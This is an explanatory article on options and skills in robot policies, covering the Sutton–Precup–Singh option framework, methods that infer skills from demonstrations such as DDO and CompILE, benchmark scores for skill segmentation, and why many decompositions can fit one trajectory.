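# Options and compositional skills as interpretable structure in robot policies

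## What options and skills are

Options and skills are units for describing robot behaviour that lasts longer than a single motor command. An arm that moves a block from a table to a tray may issue sixty commands in six seconds, but a person watching would name four steps: reach, grasp, carry and release. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward, the formal name for such a unit has been "option" since 1999. "Skill" is a looser word, and Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) count at least five senses of it in *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques*. In the broad sense, a skill is any reusable stretch of behaviour longer than one action. Engineers use skills to train robots and to plan. Skills can also help people interpret a robot, because four named steps are far easier to follow than sixty motor commands, but only if those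 steps match how the robot's controller works.

### Policies and demonstrations

That controller is called a policy. It is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes (camera images, joint angles, sometimes touch) to its next action. The action changes the world, and the robot then observes the changed world and acts again. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, is organised around this loop. A rollout is one run of a policy through the loop, in simulation or on a robot. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one attempt at a task, whether by a policy or a person.

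Many robot policies learn from trajectories demonstrated by people. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes this approach, imitation learning, as learning directly from an expert, who either steers the robot remotely (teleoperation) or performs the task on video. Its simplest form is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action from each recorded observation. The recordings carry no skill labels unless somebody adds them. They also have gaps, so a small error by the policy can put the robot in a situation that no demonstrator recorded. What the policy does there depends on what it learned from the recordings, which may not be what the demonstrator intended.

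### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the block in the tray" and produces robot actions. It starts from a network already trained on images and text. According to *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (Kuramshin, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026), the prevailing design has a vision-language backbone that encodes the images and words, and a smaller network, the action expert, that turns the backbone's features into motor commands. The paper's experiments use π0.5, which has a three-billion-parameter backbone and an action expert that produces 32 actions at a time.

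A fixed-length block of future actions like this is an action chunk. In *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) write that chunking is popular because the policy runs only once every several steps and because actions generated together make a more consistent movement than actions sampled one by one. Running the policy less often matters more as backbones grow. *ScaleVLA* (2026), which scales VLAs to 552 billion parameters, runs the backbone once per chunk and repeats only the action head, the part that produces the commands.

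*ScaleVLA* uses a typical training objective, which doesn't involve skills. Training blends a demonstrated chunk *A* with random noise *ε* of the same shape, as (1 − *τ*)*ε* + *τA* for some *τ* between 0 and 1. The action head learns to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated motion, with a squared-error loss on motor values. To act, the head starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions in four steps. If the trained network contains anything like a "grasp", it is because that helped it predict motor values.

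The backbone and the expert are usually both transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each item that a transformer processes, such as an image patch or one action in the chunk, has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The two stacks also connect at many depths. In the layout that *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs* (2026) adopts from π0.5 and another VLA, layer *i* of the expert reads from layer *i* − 1 of the backbone. Researchers therefore have many places to look for skills inside a VLA.

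### The option triple

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option as a triple (*I*, *π*, *β*):

- The initiation set *I* contains the states in which the option may start.
- The internal policy *π* gives the probability *π*(*s*, *a*) of taking action *a* in state *s* while the option runs.
- The termination condition *β* gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends on arriving there.

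Once an option starts, *π* supplies an action and the world moves to a new state *s*′. The option then ends with probability *β*(*s*′); otherwise *π* supplies the next action. For a door-opening option, Sutton and colleagues suggest an initiation set of states with a door present, an internal policy that reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, and a termination condition that recognises an open door. A single motor action also fits the definition, as an option that always ends after one step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that an option is more than a label. This matters for interpretation because labelling a stretch of video "grasp" does not specify where the option can start, how it acts or when it ends.

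Suppose the block-and-tray trajectory has 60 steps and divides like this:

| Option | Steps | May start when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1–24 | the hand is empty and more than 5 cm from the block | the fingertips come within 5 cm of the block |
| Grasp | 25–31 | the fingertips are within 5 cm of the block and do not hold it | the fingers hold the block |
| Carry | 32–54 | the fingers hold the block away from the tray | the block is at the tray |
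| Release | 55–60 | the fingers surround the block at the tray | the block rests in the tray, clear of the fingers |

Sixty motor choices have become four skill choices. The table gives only the normal endings, and a usable option needs more. Written out in full, grasp looks like this:

- ***I***: every state in which the fingertips are within 5 cm of the block and do not hold it.
- ***π***: if the block is not between the fingers, open them and move the hand until it is; if it is, close them.
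- ***β***: 1 if the fingers hold the block; 1 if the block is more than 5 cm away; 0 in every other state.

The 5 cm clause in *β* handles failure by ending grasp if the block rolls off, so that reach can start again. *I* contains exactly the states in which *β* is 0. This follows an assumption that Sutton and colleagues call natural, that an option can start wherever it can continue, and it means *π* only has to be defined on *I*. If the designer added a rule that ends grasp after 20 steps, *β* would depend on the step count as well as the state. Grasp would then be semi-Markov, meaning that it can depend on what has happened since it started, but on nothing earlier. An option that depends only on the current state is Markov.

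The theory is written in terms of states, but a real robot has only observations, so its termination conditions must rely on estimates. For example, a skill might end when the fingers hold the block, but Gao and colleagues point out that a closed gripper alone does not confirm a secure grasp.

Each option in the table ends where the next may start. In *Option Discovery Using Deep Skill Chaining*, Bagaria and Konidaris (2020) build options for simulated robots this way, working backwards from the goal. The termination condition of each new option is the initiation set of the option that should follow it, and a time limit ends the option if the robot never gets there.

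Where one option ends and the next begins can matter a good deal. *OneDemo* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats one successful demonstration as an ordered sequence of options. At the start of each option, a learned policy outputs only a duration and a rigid shift and rotation that fits the recorded motion to the objects' new positions. Across 15 simulated tasks, success averaged 67.3% with untrained durations and 89.7% with learned ones. Learning the shifts and rotations as well raised it to 92.7%, so most of the gain came from learning when each option should end.

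### Choosing among options

Something has to select the next option when one ends. That is the policy over options, usually written *μ*, which gives a probability to each option available in the current state. In the running example it acts at steps 1, 25, 32 and 55, and the internal policies handle everything in between. (In *OneDemo* the order is fixed, which leaves *μ* nothing to do.)

Seen from outside, *μ* and its options together are an ordinary policy that issues one motor command per step, which Sutton and colleagues call the flat policy. The correct action can depend on which option is running as well as on the state. When the block is in the tray with the fingers loosely round it, for example, grasp would close the fingers and release would open them. The controller therefore has to store which option is running or work it out from what happened earlier. In a neural network, the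 number or vector that stands for the skill now running is called a skill code. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that "skill" in recent work sometimes means this identifier instead of the behaviour.

In the standard model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process, there is a decision at every time step, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The decisions of *μ* come at irregular intervals, 24 steps apart, then 7, then 23. Forecasting the result of choosing grasp therefore requires the joint probability of where it will end and how long it will take, along with the reward on the way. Nothing that happened before grasp began affects that forecast. Between decisions, however, the state alone does not determine the next action, as the example of the fingers in the tray showed. A process that is Markov at its decision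 points, with variable gaps between them, is called a semi-Markov decision process. Sutton and colleagues prove that any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, is a semi-Markov decision process.

Duration enters the value of an option through discounting, the convention that later rewards count for less:

*Q*(*s*, *o*) = E[*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + … + *γ*ᵏ⁻¹*r*ₖ + *γ*ᵏ*V*(*s*′)]

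Here option *o* starts in state *s*, lasts a random number *k* of steps and ends in *s*′; *V*(*s*′) is the value of continuing from *s*′, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. With *γ* = 0.9, *V*(*s*′) is multiplied by about 0.48 after a 7-step grasp and by about 0.08 after a 24-step reach. The formula assumes that an option, once chosen, runs until it terminates. If the robot may instead switch when another option has a higher value, it can choose a new option at any step.

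Sutton and colleagues illustrate planning with options in a small grid world of four rooms. Each of their eight options takes the agent to one of a room's doorways. When the goal was in a doorway, planning over these options found a complete optimal policy in two iterations, while planning over single moves spread correct values by only one cell per iteration. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could never reach it. A small set of skills can therefore omit behaviour that the task needs, as can a description in terms of those skills.

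### Chunks and subgoals

An action chunk lasts many steps, like an option, but it ends after a set number of them. Shin and colleagues explain that a chunk is formally an extreme kind of option, a macro-action, in which every action and the number of steps are fixed at the start, whatever states the robot meets on the way. Suppose a policy with 32-action chunks, like π0.5, executed each one in full on the block-and-tray task. The first chunk would contain all of reach, all of grasp and one step of carry. If the block slipped at step 27, the hand would lift anyway, whereas the grasp option would open the fingers and try again.

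Chunks can vary in length. Shin and colleagues' method picks the length with the highest estimated value in each state. For a simulated ant-like robot in a maze, it picks short chunks near corners and long ones where the path is predictable. These lengths reflect how far ahead it is useful to commit, and a chunk need not end when the robot completes something a person would name. The chunk boundaries of a VLA are therefore poor evidence about its skills.

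A subgoal is closer to an option, but it specifies only the outcome. For example, the subgoal "the fingers hold the block" leaves open where the attempt may begin and how the hand should move. Sutton and colleagues formalise a subgoal by assigning values to a set of end states and then training an option's internal policy to finish in the valuable ones. Different movements, such as grasping from above or from the side, can serve the same subgoal. Evidence of a subgoal inside a policy therefore establishes less than evidence of an option, because the network may represent where the hand should end up without having a separate routine for getting there.

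### What a decomposition describes

"Reach, grasp, carry, release" can be a claim about the recorded behaviour. It is then a segmentation, which divides the trajectory into consecutive stretches and assigns a skill to each. One can judge a segmentation without knowing what produced the motion, because a teleoperator, a hand-written program and a neural network could all produce the same 60 steps.

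Saying that a policy has skills can also be a claim about its architecture. Bagaria and Konidaris give each option its own network, which outputs joint torques until the option reaches its goal or runs out of time. A separate network then chooses the next option. Each skill is therefore an identifiable part of the program, but training determines what it does, so it may not match a behavior that a person would name, such as grasping.

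The claim may instead concern the computation of a policy trained without skills, such as a VLA trained only to match demonstrated actions. Klissarov and colleagues accept that a single undivided network may encode options implicitly in its parameters. Because the network's design doesn't specify these options, researchers have to find them in the weights or in the activations, the values the network computes as it runs.

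A decomposition of a policy into skills is faithful when the skills are intermediate steps in how the policy computes its actions. This means that some internal quantity determines which skill is running, and the actions depend on that quantity. If the policy computes its actions another way, the decomposition only describes the behaviour, even if it divides the motion neatly.

The difference shows when something goes wrong. Suppose two policies produce the same 60 steps whenever the task succeeds. One runs the grasp option written out above. The other has learned that lifting follows closed fingers near the table, because it did in every demonstration. If the fingers close and miss the block, the first policy opens them and tries again, while the second carries an empty hand to the tray. An engineer who had only the four-part segmentation would have predicted the same recovery for both.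 The engineer also couldn't identify the cause from the recorded failure alone because, as Gao and colleagues observe, a missed grasp may result from an outdated position estimate, an unsuitable grip or a late movement.

The same difficulty affects correction. Klissarov and colleagues hope that people will follow a robot's decisions and give feedback at the level of skills. If the first policy lifts too early, an obvious repair is to make the test for "the fingers hold the block" in *β* stricter. The second policy has no such test, and the remedy might be new demonstrations that include missed grasps. The difficulty also affects planners. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) describes a plan for a robot told to bring a book from a table to a sofa, in which picking up the book establishes the condition for placing it. He warns that learned policies give only weak guarantees about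 what will happen and why. If a planner treats "grasp" as finished when the robot has only closed its fingers, it will go on to the placing step even though the robot never picked up the book.

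## Inferring options from recorded trajectories

A recording of the block-and-tray task lists what the robot observed and what its motors did at each of the 60 steps, but not which option was running, because the person steering the arm doesn't write that down. A designer can label each step with its option by hand, or an algorithm can treat the running option as a hidden variable, one that is missing from the recording but would make the recorded actions easier to predict if it were known.

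The standard tool for such problems is the hidden Markov model, which describes a process that moves between unobserved modes, each with its own pattern of data. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) notes that in a robot demonstration the modes can stand for skills. To become an option, a mode needs an internal policy, so that the action depends on the state, and a termination condition, so that the state also affects when the mode ends. In *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options*, Fox, Stoica and colleagues (2017) fitted a model of this kind with neural networks, using an algorithm called Discovery of Deep Options (DDO).

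### The model behind DDO

DDO assumes that the demonstrations came from a controller with options. Each option has its own internal policy *π* and termination probability *β*. When an option ends, the policy over options, *μ*, samples the next one, which may be the same option again. The model has no initiation sets and relies on *μ* to give an option low probability in states where it works badly.

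Write *o*ₜ for the option running at step *t*, and let *b*ₜ be 1 if the previous option has just ended and 0 if it continues. The joint probability of the actions, the running options and the terminations is then

*P* = *μ*(*o*₁ | *s*₁) · ∏ *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *o*ₜ) · ∏ *c*ₜ

The product of *π* terms covers every step, and the product of *c* terms covers every step after step 1. Each *c*ₜ is the probability of what happened to the previous option:

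- If it ended (*b*ₜ = 1), *c*ₜ = *β*(*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ₋₁) · *μ*(*o*ₜ | *s*ₜ).
- If it continued (*b*ₜ = 0), *c*ₜ = 1 − *β*(*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ₋₁), and *o*ₜ must equal *o*ₜ₋₁.

The full expression also contains the probability of each new state given the previous state and action. These probabilities are the same for every possible explanation of a recording, so they cancel, and DDO needs no model of how the world behaves.

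### Six actions, two options

Suppose a recording consists of the actions R R R L L L, where R means right and L means left, and the two options are Right and Left. The Right option outputs R with probability 0.9 and L with probability 0.1, and the Left option does the reverse. Before each new step, the running option ends with probability 0.2. If it ends, *μ* picks either option with probability 0.5.

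The option changes from one step to the next with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. It stays the same with probability 0.9, which is 0.8 for continuing plus 0.1 for ending and being drawn again.

One explanation of the recording is that Right runs for all six steps. Another is that Right runs for three steps and Left for the remaining three. Both give the first three actions the same probability. The last three actions are all L, and Left gives each a probability of 0.9 where Right gives it 0.1, so switching makes those actions 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 times as likely. However, switching has a probability of 0.1 where continuing with Right has 0.9, which reduces this advantage by a factor of 9. The second explanation is therefore 729 / 9 = 81 times as likely as the first.

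The answer depends on how distinct the options are. If each produced its preferred action with probability 0.6, the actions would be only 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as likely with the switch as without it. Dividing by 9 gives 0.375, so staying in Right would explain the same six actions better.

### The forward-backward pass and the update

There are 64 ways to assign two options to six steps, and the number doubles with every further step. DDO avoids listing them by making two passes over the recording. Let *k*(*o* → *o*′) be the total probability of having *o*′ at the next step after *o* at this one, 0.9 or 0.1 in the example. The forward pass computes *φ*ₜ(*o*), the probability of all actions before step *t* together with option *o* running at *t*:

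*φ*ₜ₊₁(*o*′) = Σₒ *φ*ₜ(*o*) · *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *o*) · *k*(*o* → *o*′)

The backward pass starts from the end and computes *ω*ₜ(*o*), the probability of the action at step *t* and all later actions if *o* is running at *t*:

*ω*ₜ(*o*) = *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *o*) · Σₒ′ *k*(*o* → *o*′) · *ω*ₜ₊₁(*o*′)

At step 4 of the example, the forward values are 0.270 for Right and 0.034 for Left. Right is ahead because the three actions so far were all R. The backward values are 0.009 and 0.599, because three L actions follow. Multiplying gives 0.0024 for Right and 0.0204 for Left, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89. The same calculation at every step produces a soft segmentation:

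| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded action | R | R | R | L | L | L |
| Probability that Right is running | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

So far the options were known. In practice DDO has to learn them as well, and it does so by alternating between the two passes and a small change to the networks. The passes yield four weights for each option and step: *u*, the probability that the option is running; *v*, the probability that *μ* has just selected it; *w*, the probability that it is running and will continue; and *u* − *w*, the probability that it is running and about to end. The networks then move a small distance along the gradient of the data's log-probability, which is a weighted sum of these terms:

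- *u*ₜ(*o*) · ∇ log *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *o*), which makes each option more likely to produce the actions assigned to it;
- *v*ₜ(*o*) · ∇ log *μ*(*o* | *s*ₜ), which makes *μ* more likely to select the options that appear to have started;
- (*u*ₜ(*o*) − *w*ₜ(*o*)) · ∇ log *β*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *o*) + *w*ₜ(*o*) · ∇ log(1 − *β*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *o*)), which raises the termination probability where the option seems to end and lowers it where the option seems to continue.

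In the example, about 95% of Right's total weight falls on R actions, so the update raises its probability of R from 0.9 towards 0.95. If Right is running at step 3, the chance that it ends before step 4 is about 0.89, far above the assumed 0.2. If it is running at step 1, the chance that it ends before step 2 is only 0.12. When *β* can depend on the state, the update therefore raises *β* in the state where the direction changes and lowers it in the state at step 2. Repeating the cycle makes the options more distinct and the boundaries between them clearer.

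The older expectation-maximisation method makes the same two passes, then solves directly for the best parameters. Fox and colleagues replaced that last step with a gradient step because there is no direct way to solve for a deep network's best weights.

### What DDO and DDCO found

Fox and colleagues tested DDO's segmentations on JIGSAWS, a dataset in which eight surgeons used a da Vinci surgical robot to perform three training exercises (suturing, knot tying and needle passing) five times each. Experts had labelled the activity in every frame. DDO received camera images and arm movements but none of the labels. Of the option boundaries it found, 72% had exactly one expert boundary within a 300-millisecond window around them, compared with 14% for random guessing.

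That was a strong result in 2017 for a method without labels, but the measure is narrower than the paper's phrase "72% accuracy" suggests. It counts only the boundaries that DDO proposed, so an expert boundary that DDO missed does not lower the score. It also doesn't check whether DDO assigns the same option to repeated movements, so DDO could assign three different options to three instances of the same needle-passing movement without lowering its score.

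*DDCO* (Krishnan, Fox and colleagues) adapts the method to continuous motor commands. Each option outputs an average command, and the probability of the recorded command falls with its squared distance from that average. Fitting an option is therefore squared-error regression with each step weighted by *u*. The high-level policy can also issue a motor command directly in states that no option covers.

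DDCO's experiments measured how well robots performed tasks, not whether the discovered options matched human labels. In simulation, a three-jointed arm had to push a box to random goals without toppling it. A policy built from discovered options reached the maximum reward after 30 demonstrations, while a single network without options needed 60. On a physical da Vinci robot, DDCO inserted a needle in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 for the next-best method, and in a bin-picking task it grasped a single object in 66 of 99 attempts. The options were useful for learning, but an option can speed up learning without matching anything a surgeon would name.

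### CompILE and whole segments

Kipf, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CompILE*, start from segments instead of steps. Their model divides a trajectory into *M* consecutive segments and gives segment *i* a single code *z*ᵢ, taken in their experiments from a fixed list. One network, *π*(*a* | *s*, *z*), serves as the internal policy for all the codes. For a given set of boundaries and codes, the probability of the recording is

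∏ᵢ [ *p*(*e*ᵢ | *e*ᵢ₋₁) · *p*(*z*ᵢ) · ∏ *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *z*ᵢ) ]

where *e*ᵢ is the step just after segment *i* ends and the inner product covers the steps inside the segment. The term *p*(*z*ᵢ) treats all codes as equally likely beforehand. The term *p*(*e*ᵢ | *e*ᵢ₋₁) is a Poisson distribution, which favours segments close to a chosen length *λ*. Kipf and colleagues included it to prevent two kinds of collapse: segments that shrink to one step each, and a single segment that covers the whole recording.

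CompILE trains a recurrent network to predict segment boundaries from the recording, whereas DDO sums over every possible segmentation. For each segment, the network outputs a probability for every possible end point, and these probabilities are converted into a soft mask that gives each step a weight. Suppose that for R R R L L L the network gives probability 0.8 to a new segment starting at step 4 and 0.2 to one starting at step 5. In the first segment, steps 1 to 3 then have weight 1, step 4 has weight 0.2, and steps 5 and 6 have weight 0. Each action's contribution to a segment's loss is multiplied by its weight. Because the weights vary smoothly, gradient descent can adjust the boundary's position. After each segment, the mask hides the steps already explained, and the same network processes the rest. After training, CompILE replaces the soft boundaries with hard ones.

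The training objective is the evidence lower bound, the usual one for variational autoencoders:

E[log *π*(actions | states, boundaries, codes)] − KL(guess ‖ prior)

The expectation is high when the guessed boundaries and codes let the policy network reproduce the demonstrated actions. The KL term measures how much the probability distribution over guesses differs from the Poisson and uniform priors, and penalises larger differences.

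A step-by-step hidden Markov model like DDO's estimates at each state whether the current option should end. CompILE places a boundary after reading the steps that follow it, which a robot in the middle of a task cannot do. Kipf and colleagues therefore train a separate termination network to imitate the boundaries without seeing later steps. In DDO the termination condition is part of the fitted model, so its output is closer to a usable set of options. However, CompILE's code can summarise a whole stretch of movement and can be a continuous vector, not only one of a few labels.

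Results were mixed on the task closest to robotics, in which a simulated two-link arm touches coloured targets in a given order. After training on recordings with three targets, CompILE recovered the exact boundaries with 62% accuracy on new three-target recordings and 42% on five-target ones. A simpler method, which places boundaries at surprising actions, scored 25% and 22%. When Kipf and colleagues supplied the correct codes during training, but still no boundaries, accuracy rose to more than 98% in both cases. The main difficulty was deciding what should count as the same skill. In a separate grid-world experiment, the instructions named types of object, but CompILE's codes mostly represented locations.

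### Scores on recent robot data

The highest scores of 2025 and 2026 come from methods that use information beyond recorded states and actions, such as human labels or a known order of skills. Most are scored on how well their predicted segments overlap with human ones. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of steps that a predicted segment and a human one share, divided by the number that either covers. F1@0.7 counts a prediction as correct if its IoU is at least 0.7, and penalises both missed and surplus segments. Skill F1@0.7 also requires the right label. The edit score compares the order of labels and ignores timing.

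Under these measures, the same timing error lowers the score of a short skill more than that of a long one. In the block-and-tray trajectory, grasp lasts from step 25 to step 31. A prediction that runs two steps late, from 27 to 33, has an IoU of 5/9, or 0.56, and fails. The same two-step delay on the 24-step reach gives 22/26, or 0.85, and passes.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAtom*, built a benchmark of 500 robot trajectories with 4,018 human-marked segments and 15 kinds of skill. A model receives the video and the task instruction and must return labelled segments. The authors compared general-purpose models with RoboAtom-Anno, which they trained on their own annotations from other tasks:

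| Model | F1@0.7 | Skill F1@0.7 | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.4 | 16.1 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 28.0 | 21.4 | 63.4 |
| RoboAtom-Anno, 9 billion parameters | 41.0 | 30.1 | 76.7 |
| RoboAtom-Anno, 27 billion parameters | 43.2 | 33.8 | 76.8 |

All four recover the order of skills much better than the timing. Even the best puts the right label on a well-placed segment only about a third of the time. Wei and colleagues suggest that general video models learned from descriptions of what happens that don't include the timing.

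Finding when each skill starts and ends is much easier when the order of the skills is known in advance. PhysExtend, a second method in *RoboAtom*, takes one human-labelled recording of a task and transfers its skill sequence to other recordings of that task. It searches for the boundaries with the lowest total penalty for departing from the reference recording's progress, for unusual durations and for disagreement with events such as the gripper closing. On 100 tasks it reached a Skill F1@0.7 of 71.0 with one reference recording and 79.3 with four. Cortex, an earlier transfer method, scored 48.5 with one.

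Human reviewers ranked the methods somewhat differently. They accepted a trajectory only if every segment was correct, and passed 69% of PhysExtend's, 46% of GPT-5.6-sol's and 37% of Cortex's, although Cortex had a higher Skill F1 than GPT-5.6-sol (48.5 versus 35.0). Wei and colleagues point out that some transitions have several reasonable boundaries, and that a long segment can have a high IoU even if one of its boundaries is badly placed. An overlap score is therefore only a rough guide to whether a person would accept the segmentation.

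In narrower settings, inferred segments can match human labels almost completely. *DexStitch* (2026) trained a classifier on 216 human demonstrations and tested it on 24 more. The classifier found 242 segments, compared with 241 in the human labels, and got the order of skills right in all but one episode. On the movements between skills, its F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.41 and 0.18 for two general vision-language models that weren't trained on the task. The skill set was fixed and the test recordings came from the same collection as the training ones, so these results don't show how well the classifier would do on an unfamiliar task.

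*Learning Forward & Reverse Skills from a Single Unfinished Demonstration* (2026) segments a recording without segment labels, using the direction of the combined translation and rotation. This suits tasks such as turning a screw. A single boundary accuracy figure means little without the tolerance, because the boundary F1 on 20 recordings rose from 0.67 when a boundary had to fall within 0.2 seconds of the human one to 0.92 within 0.5 seconds and 0.98 within 0.8 seconds.

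*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough recent comparison of unsupervised methods, using video from Minecraft and a two-dimensional relative, Craftax. Its method, HiSD, segments the video without using actions, by assigning each frame to one of *K* skill prototypes. It minimises the visual mismatch plus penalties for giving nearby frames different labels and for using the skills in unexpected proportions. On a Craftax task with five skills in a fixed order, HiSD's average IoU was 66%, against 45% for CompILE, even though CompILE was given the actions and the true order of subtasks. On the simplest task, which has only two skills, CompILE scored 76% and HiSD 63%. With 44 skills in Minecraft, HiSD scored 31% and CompILE 6%.

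In Minecraft, HiSD is better at finding segments within an episode than at finding skills that can be reused across episodes. Its F1 is 55% when its labels are matched to the true ones separately for each episode, but only 18% when each label must mean the same thing in every episode. Interpretation requires that consistency, because a label that stands for mining in one recording and crafting in the next explains very little.

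### What goes wrong

Most of these methods require the user to choose the number of skills, or at least a maximum. Fox and colleagues tuned the number based on how well a learning agent performed with the resulting options. Krishnan and colleagues automated the choice with cross-validation. For each candidate number, they trained on 90% of the demonstrations, measured the probability of the remaining 10%, and repeated this ten times. Held-out data are essential because adding options always improves the best fit to the training data. Other researchers have used a Bayesian prior, the beta process, to infer the number of active modes from the data. HiSD still works when *K* is somewhat too large, though it works best when *K* matches the true number.

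Cross-validation finds the number of options that predicts best for a particular kind of option, and this number need not be a property of the behaviour. For the box-pushing task with the full state available, Krishnan and colleagues used five options when each was a linear function and two when each was a small neural network. The linear version needs more options because a linear function can represent a narrower range of behaviour. A person might name two skills in this task, a forehand and a backhand push.

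A related failure occurs when an option is flexible enough to do everything. If the internal policy in the R R R L L L example could also see the agent's position, a single option could learn to go right in the early positions and left in the later ones, producing every recorded action with probability 0.9. It would match the actions as well as the two-option account without the penalty for switching, so it would be nine times as likely. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that one sufficiently expressive option that never ends can represent any policy. They also describe the opposite extreme, in which every option lasts one step and *μ* in effect chooses every action. Many decompositions can fit the same data equally well, and designers choose among them using small networks, length priors or penalties like HiSD's.

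The options DDO learns also depend on how training starts. In a two-room grid world, it learned one option for leaving the left room and another for leaving the right room. When Fox and colleagues grouped similar state-action pairs before training, it instead learned one option for moving from either room to the centre and another for moving from the centre into either room. Both pairs of options describe the same travel between rooms.

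Algorithms that look for sudden changes often over-segment. Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories*, worked with 71 demonstrations of a simulated arm in a kitchen, labelled only by task. After a coarse division based on vector-quantised codes, their method proposes a boundary wherever a model's prediction error begins to spike, which cut opening the microwave into several pieces. A clustering step then merges neighbouring pieces that look alike, and a final step forces every demonstration of a task into one standard skill sequence. The results look clean and line up well with the true subtasks, but some of their consistency comes from the final step, which can insert a boundary that the algorithm did not find in a particular recording.

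General video models tend to divide trajectories with few actions into too many segments and trajectories with many actions into too few. In the *RoboAtom* tests, the four models that Wei and colleagues analysed predicted about 1.5 to 1.7 times the correct number of segments on trajectories with one to four actions. On trajectories with nine or more, they merged successive actions and predicted only 0.51 to 0.65 times the correct number. *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* (2026) addresses this weakness with three stages. The first finds boundaries in the robot's motion, the second uses a vision-language model to describe each phase, and the third removes redundant cuts.

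The result depends as much on what the algorithm can observe as on how it searches. In first-person Minecraft video, walking towards wood looks the same as walking towards stone, so HiSD has to rely on the surrounding frames. Robot recordings often lack information about contact. *TacUMI* (2026) adds touch and force sensing for mounting cables, where changes of contact can be too subtle for methods that rely on cameras and joint readings. *M2R2* (2025) also combines several kinds of sensor for assembly and disassembly, and *Learning Multi-Task Robot Trajectory Segmentation from Visual and Kinematic Streams* combines images with the robot's motion. However, Wei and colleagues found that signals correspond to skills differently from robot to robot, so adding sensors doesn't give a method that works for every robot. For instance, arm readings alone can't show when a mobile robot is driving.

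What human labels represent depends on the annotation rule. In *RoboAtom*, a new segment begins only when the dominant skill changes, and repositioning the arm counts as part of a neighbouring segment. *WGO Bench*, a set of 100 robot and first-person videos with 743 marked subtasks, generally requires a visible change, such as picking up or placing an object. Under either rule, reach, grasp, carry and release would probably become two segments, pick up and place. *DexStitch* instead gives the motion between skills its own label. Annotators following the same rule can still disagree. In Wei and colleagues' work, 80.5% of transferred trajectories passed the quality check when the reference recordings for a task had matching skill sequences, compared with 57.4% when the sequences differed. The sequences differed partly because the task was executed differently and partly because of the annotators.

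### Recordings and trained policies

These methods fit everything to recordings. The internal policies in DDO are new networks trained to imitate the demonstrator. A VLA trained on the same demonstrations shares no weights or activations with DDO's options. A good segmentation therefore describes the behaviour the VLA learned from, but does not show how the VLA produces its own behaviour.

The recordings can come from a trained policy instead of a person. In one grid-world experiment, Fox and colleagues trained a neural network by reinforcement learning for 2,000 episodes, collected 100 rollouts from it and ran DDO on them. The discovered options sped up later learning. DDO still used only the states and actions, not the network's weights or activations.

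Zhu and colleagues' kitchen experiment shows that a network may have little need for the discovered skills. They trained one policy on the skill labels and an undivided one on the task label alone, then compared the errors of their one-step predictions on held-out data. The undivided policy imitated the demonstrators more closely, with an average error of 2.09, against 6.94 for the better of two skill-based versions.

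## Why one trajectory fits many decompositions, and how to test them

We can rarely tell from behaviour alone whether a policy uses skills. If a policy chooses every action from the current state, we can rewrite it as a set of options in an enormous number of ways without changing its actions.

### Any division of the states will do

Write *p*(*a* | *s*) for the flat policy, the probability of action *a* in state *s*. Choose any function *f* that assigns one option to each state, and define each option *o* like this:

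- The initiation set contains the states where *f*(*s*) = *o*.
- In those states the internal policy copies the flat policy: *π*(*a* | *s*, *o*) = *p*(*a* | *s*).
- The termination condition *β* is 0 where *f*(*s*) = *o* and 1 everywhere else.

Let the policy over options, *μ*, always select *f*(*s*). Option *f*(*s*) is then running in every state *s*, so the probability of action *a* is *π*(*a* | *s*, *f*(*s*)) = *p*(*a* | *s*), the same as under the flat policy.

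The proof holds for any *f*. In the block-and-tray task, *f* could return reach, grasp, carry or release, depending on the fingers and the block. It could also return "left" when the hand is left of the table's centre line and "right" otherwise. Each version gives a complete set of options that reproduces the policy in every state, including states that no recording contains. With four options and only 100 states, there are 4¹⁰⁰ such functions, or about 10⁶⁰.

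Testing in new situations doesn't distinguish the two descriptions either, because both describe the same policy and predict the same actions, including after a missed grasp. In the earlier missed-grasp example, a rollout could distinguish the two policies because they acted differently once the fingers closed on nothing.

The argument fails when the running option depends on the past as well as the current state. For example, when the fingers are loosely round the block in the tray, the robot could be either grasping or releasing it. The same state then leads to different actions after different histories, which no function of the state alone can reproduce. Someone without access to the controller's internals could detect this by bringing the robot to that state in two ways and comparing what it does next. They would have to record everything the policy observes, because an unrecorded force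 reading could produce the same difference without any memory. Even then, a difference would show only that the controller stores something different after the two histories, not where grasp ends and carry begins.

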